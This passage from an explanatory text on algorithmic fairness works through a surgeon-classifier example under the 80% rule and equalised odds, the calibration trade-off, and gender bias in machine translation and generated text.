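American regulators use a rule of thumb, the 80% rule, under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for another suggests discrimination. If everyone labelled as a surgeon in the example got an interview, the rates after the correction would be 14.7% for women and 36% for men, a ratio of 41%. The classifier therefore fails the 80% rule even though it satisfies equal opportunity. To pass, it would have to label 288 women as surgeons, although only 100 are.

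The correction also made the label less reliable for women. The share of women labelled surgeons who really were surgeons fell from 57% to 51%, compared with 83% for men. A recruiter who noticed this might distrust the women on the list. Raising the women's threshold would make their labels more reliable, but the classifier would miss more female surgeons.

This conflict also arises outside the example. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that scores calibrated for both groups don't in general satisfy equalised odds. Calibration here means that, for example, among people who score 0.7, 70% of the men and 70% of the women are surgeons. One compromise keeps the calibration but relaxes equalised odds, by replacing some people's scores with the average for their group. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents such methods for developers, warns that this compromise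 worsens performance for one group and doesn't guarantee fairness.

### Text has no threshold

Equalised odds needs a decision and a true answer, and much language-model output has neither. Caliskan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a translation. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", but Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." In a test of 50 occupations, the gender association of each occupation's embedding almost perfectly predicted the pronoun. The Turkish sentences don't give anyone's gender, so there is no correct pronoun and therefore no true positive rate to equalise.

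A developer could still write a rule for this case, such as showing both translations. A corpus-level constraint could similarly control how often the doctors in a model's stories are women. But a reference letter can praise a man's brilliance or a woman's kindness without any one word being wrong, and the model used to write it may never produce a score for the whole letter. Adjusting predictions works best for allocational harms in hiring and lending, where a system accepts or rejects applicants, and is much less effective against stereotypes in text.
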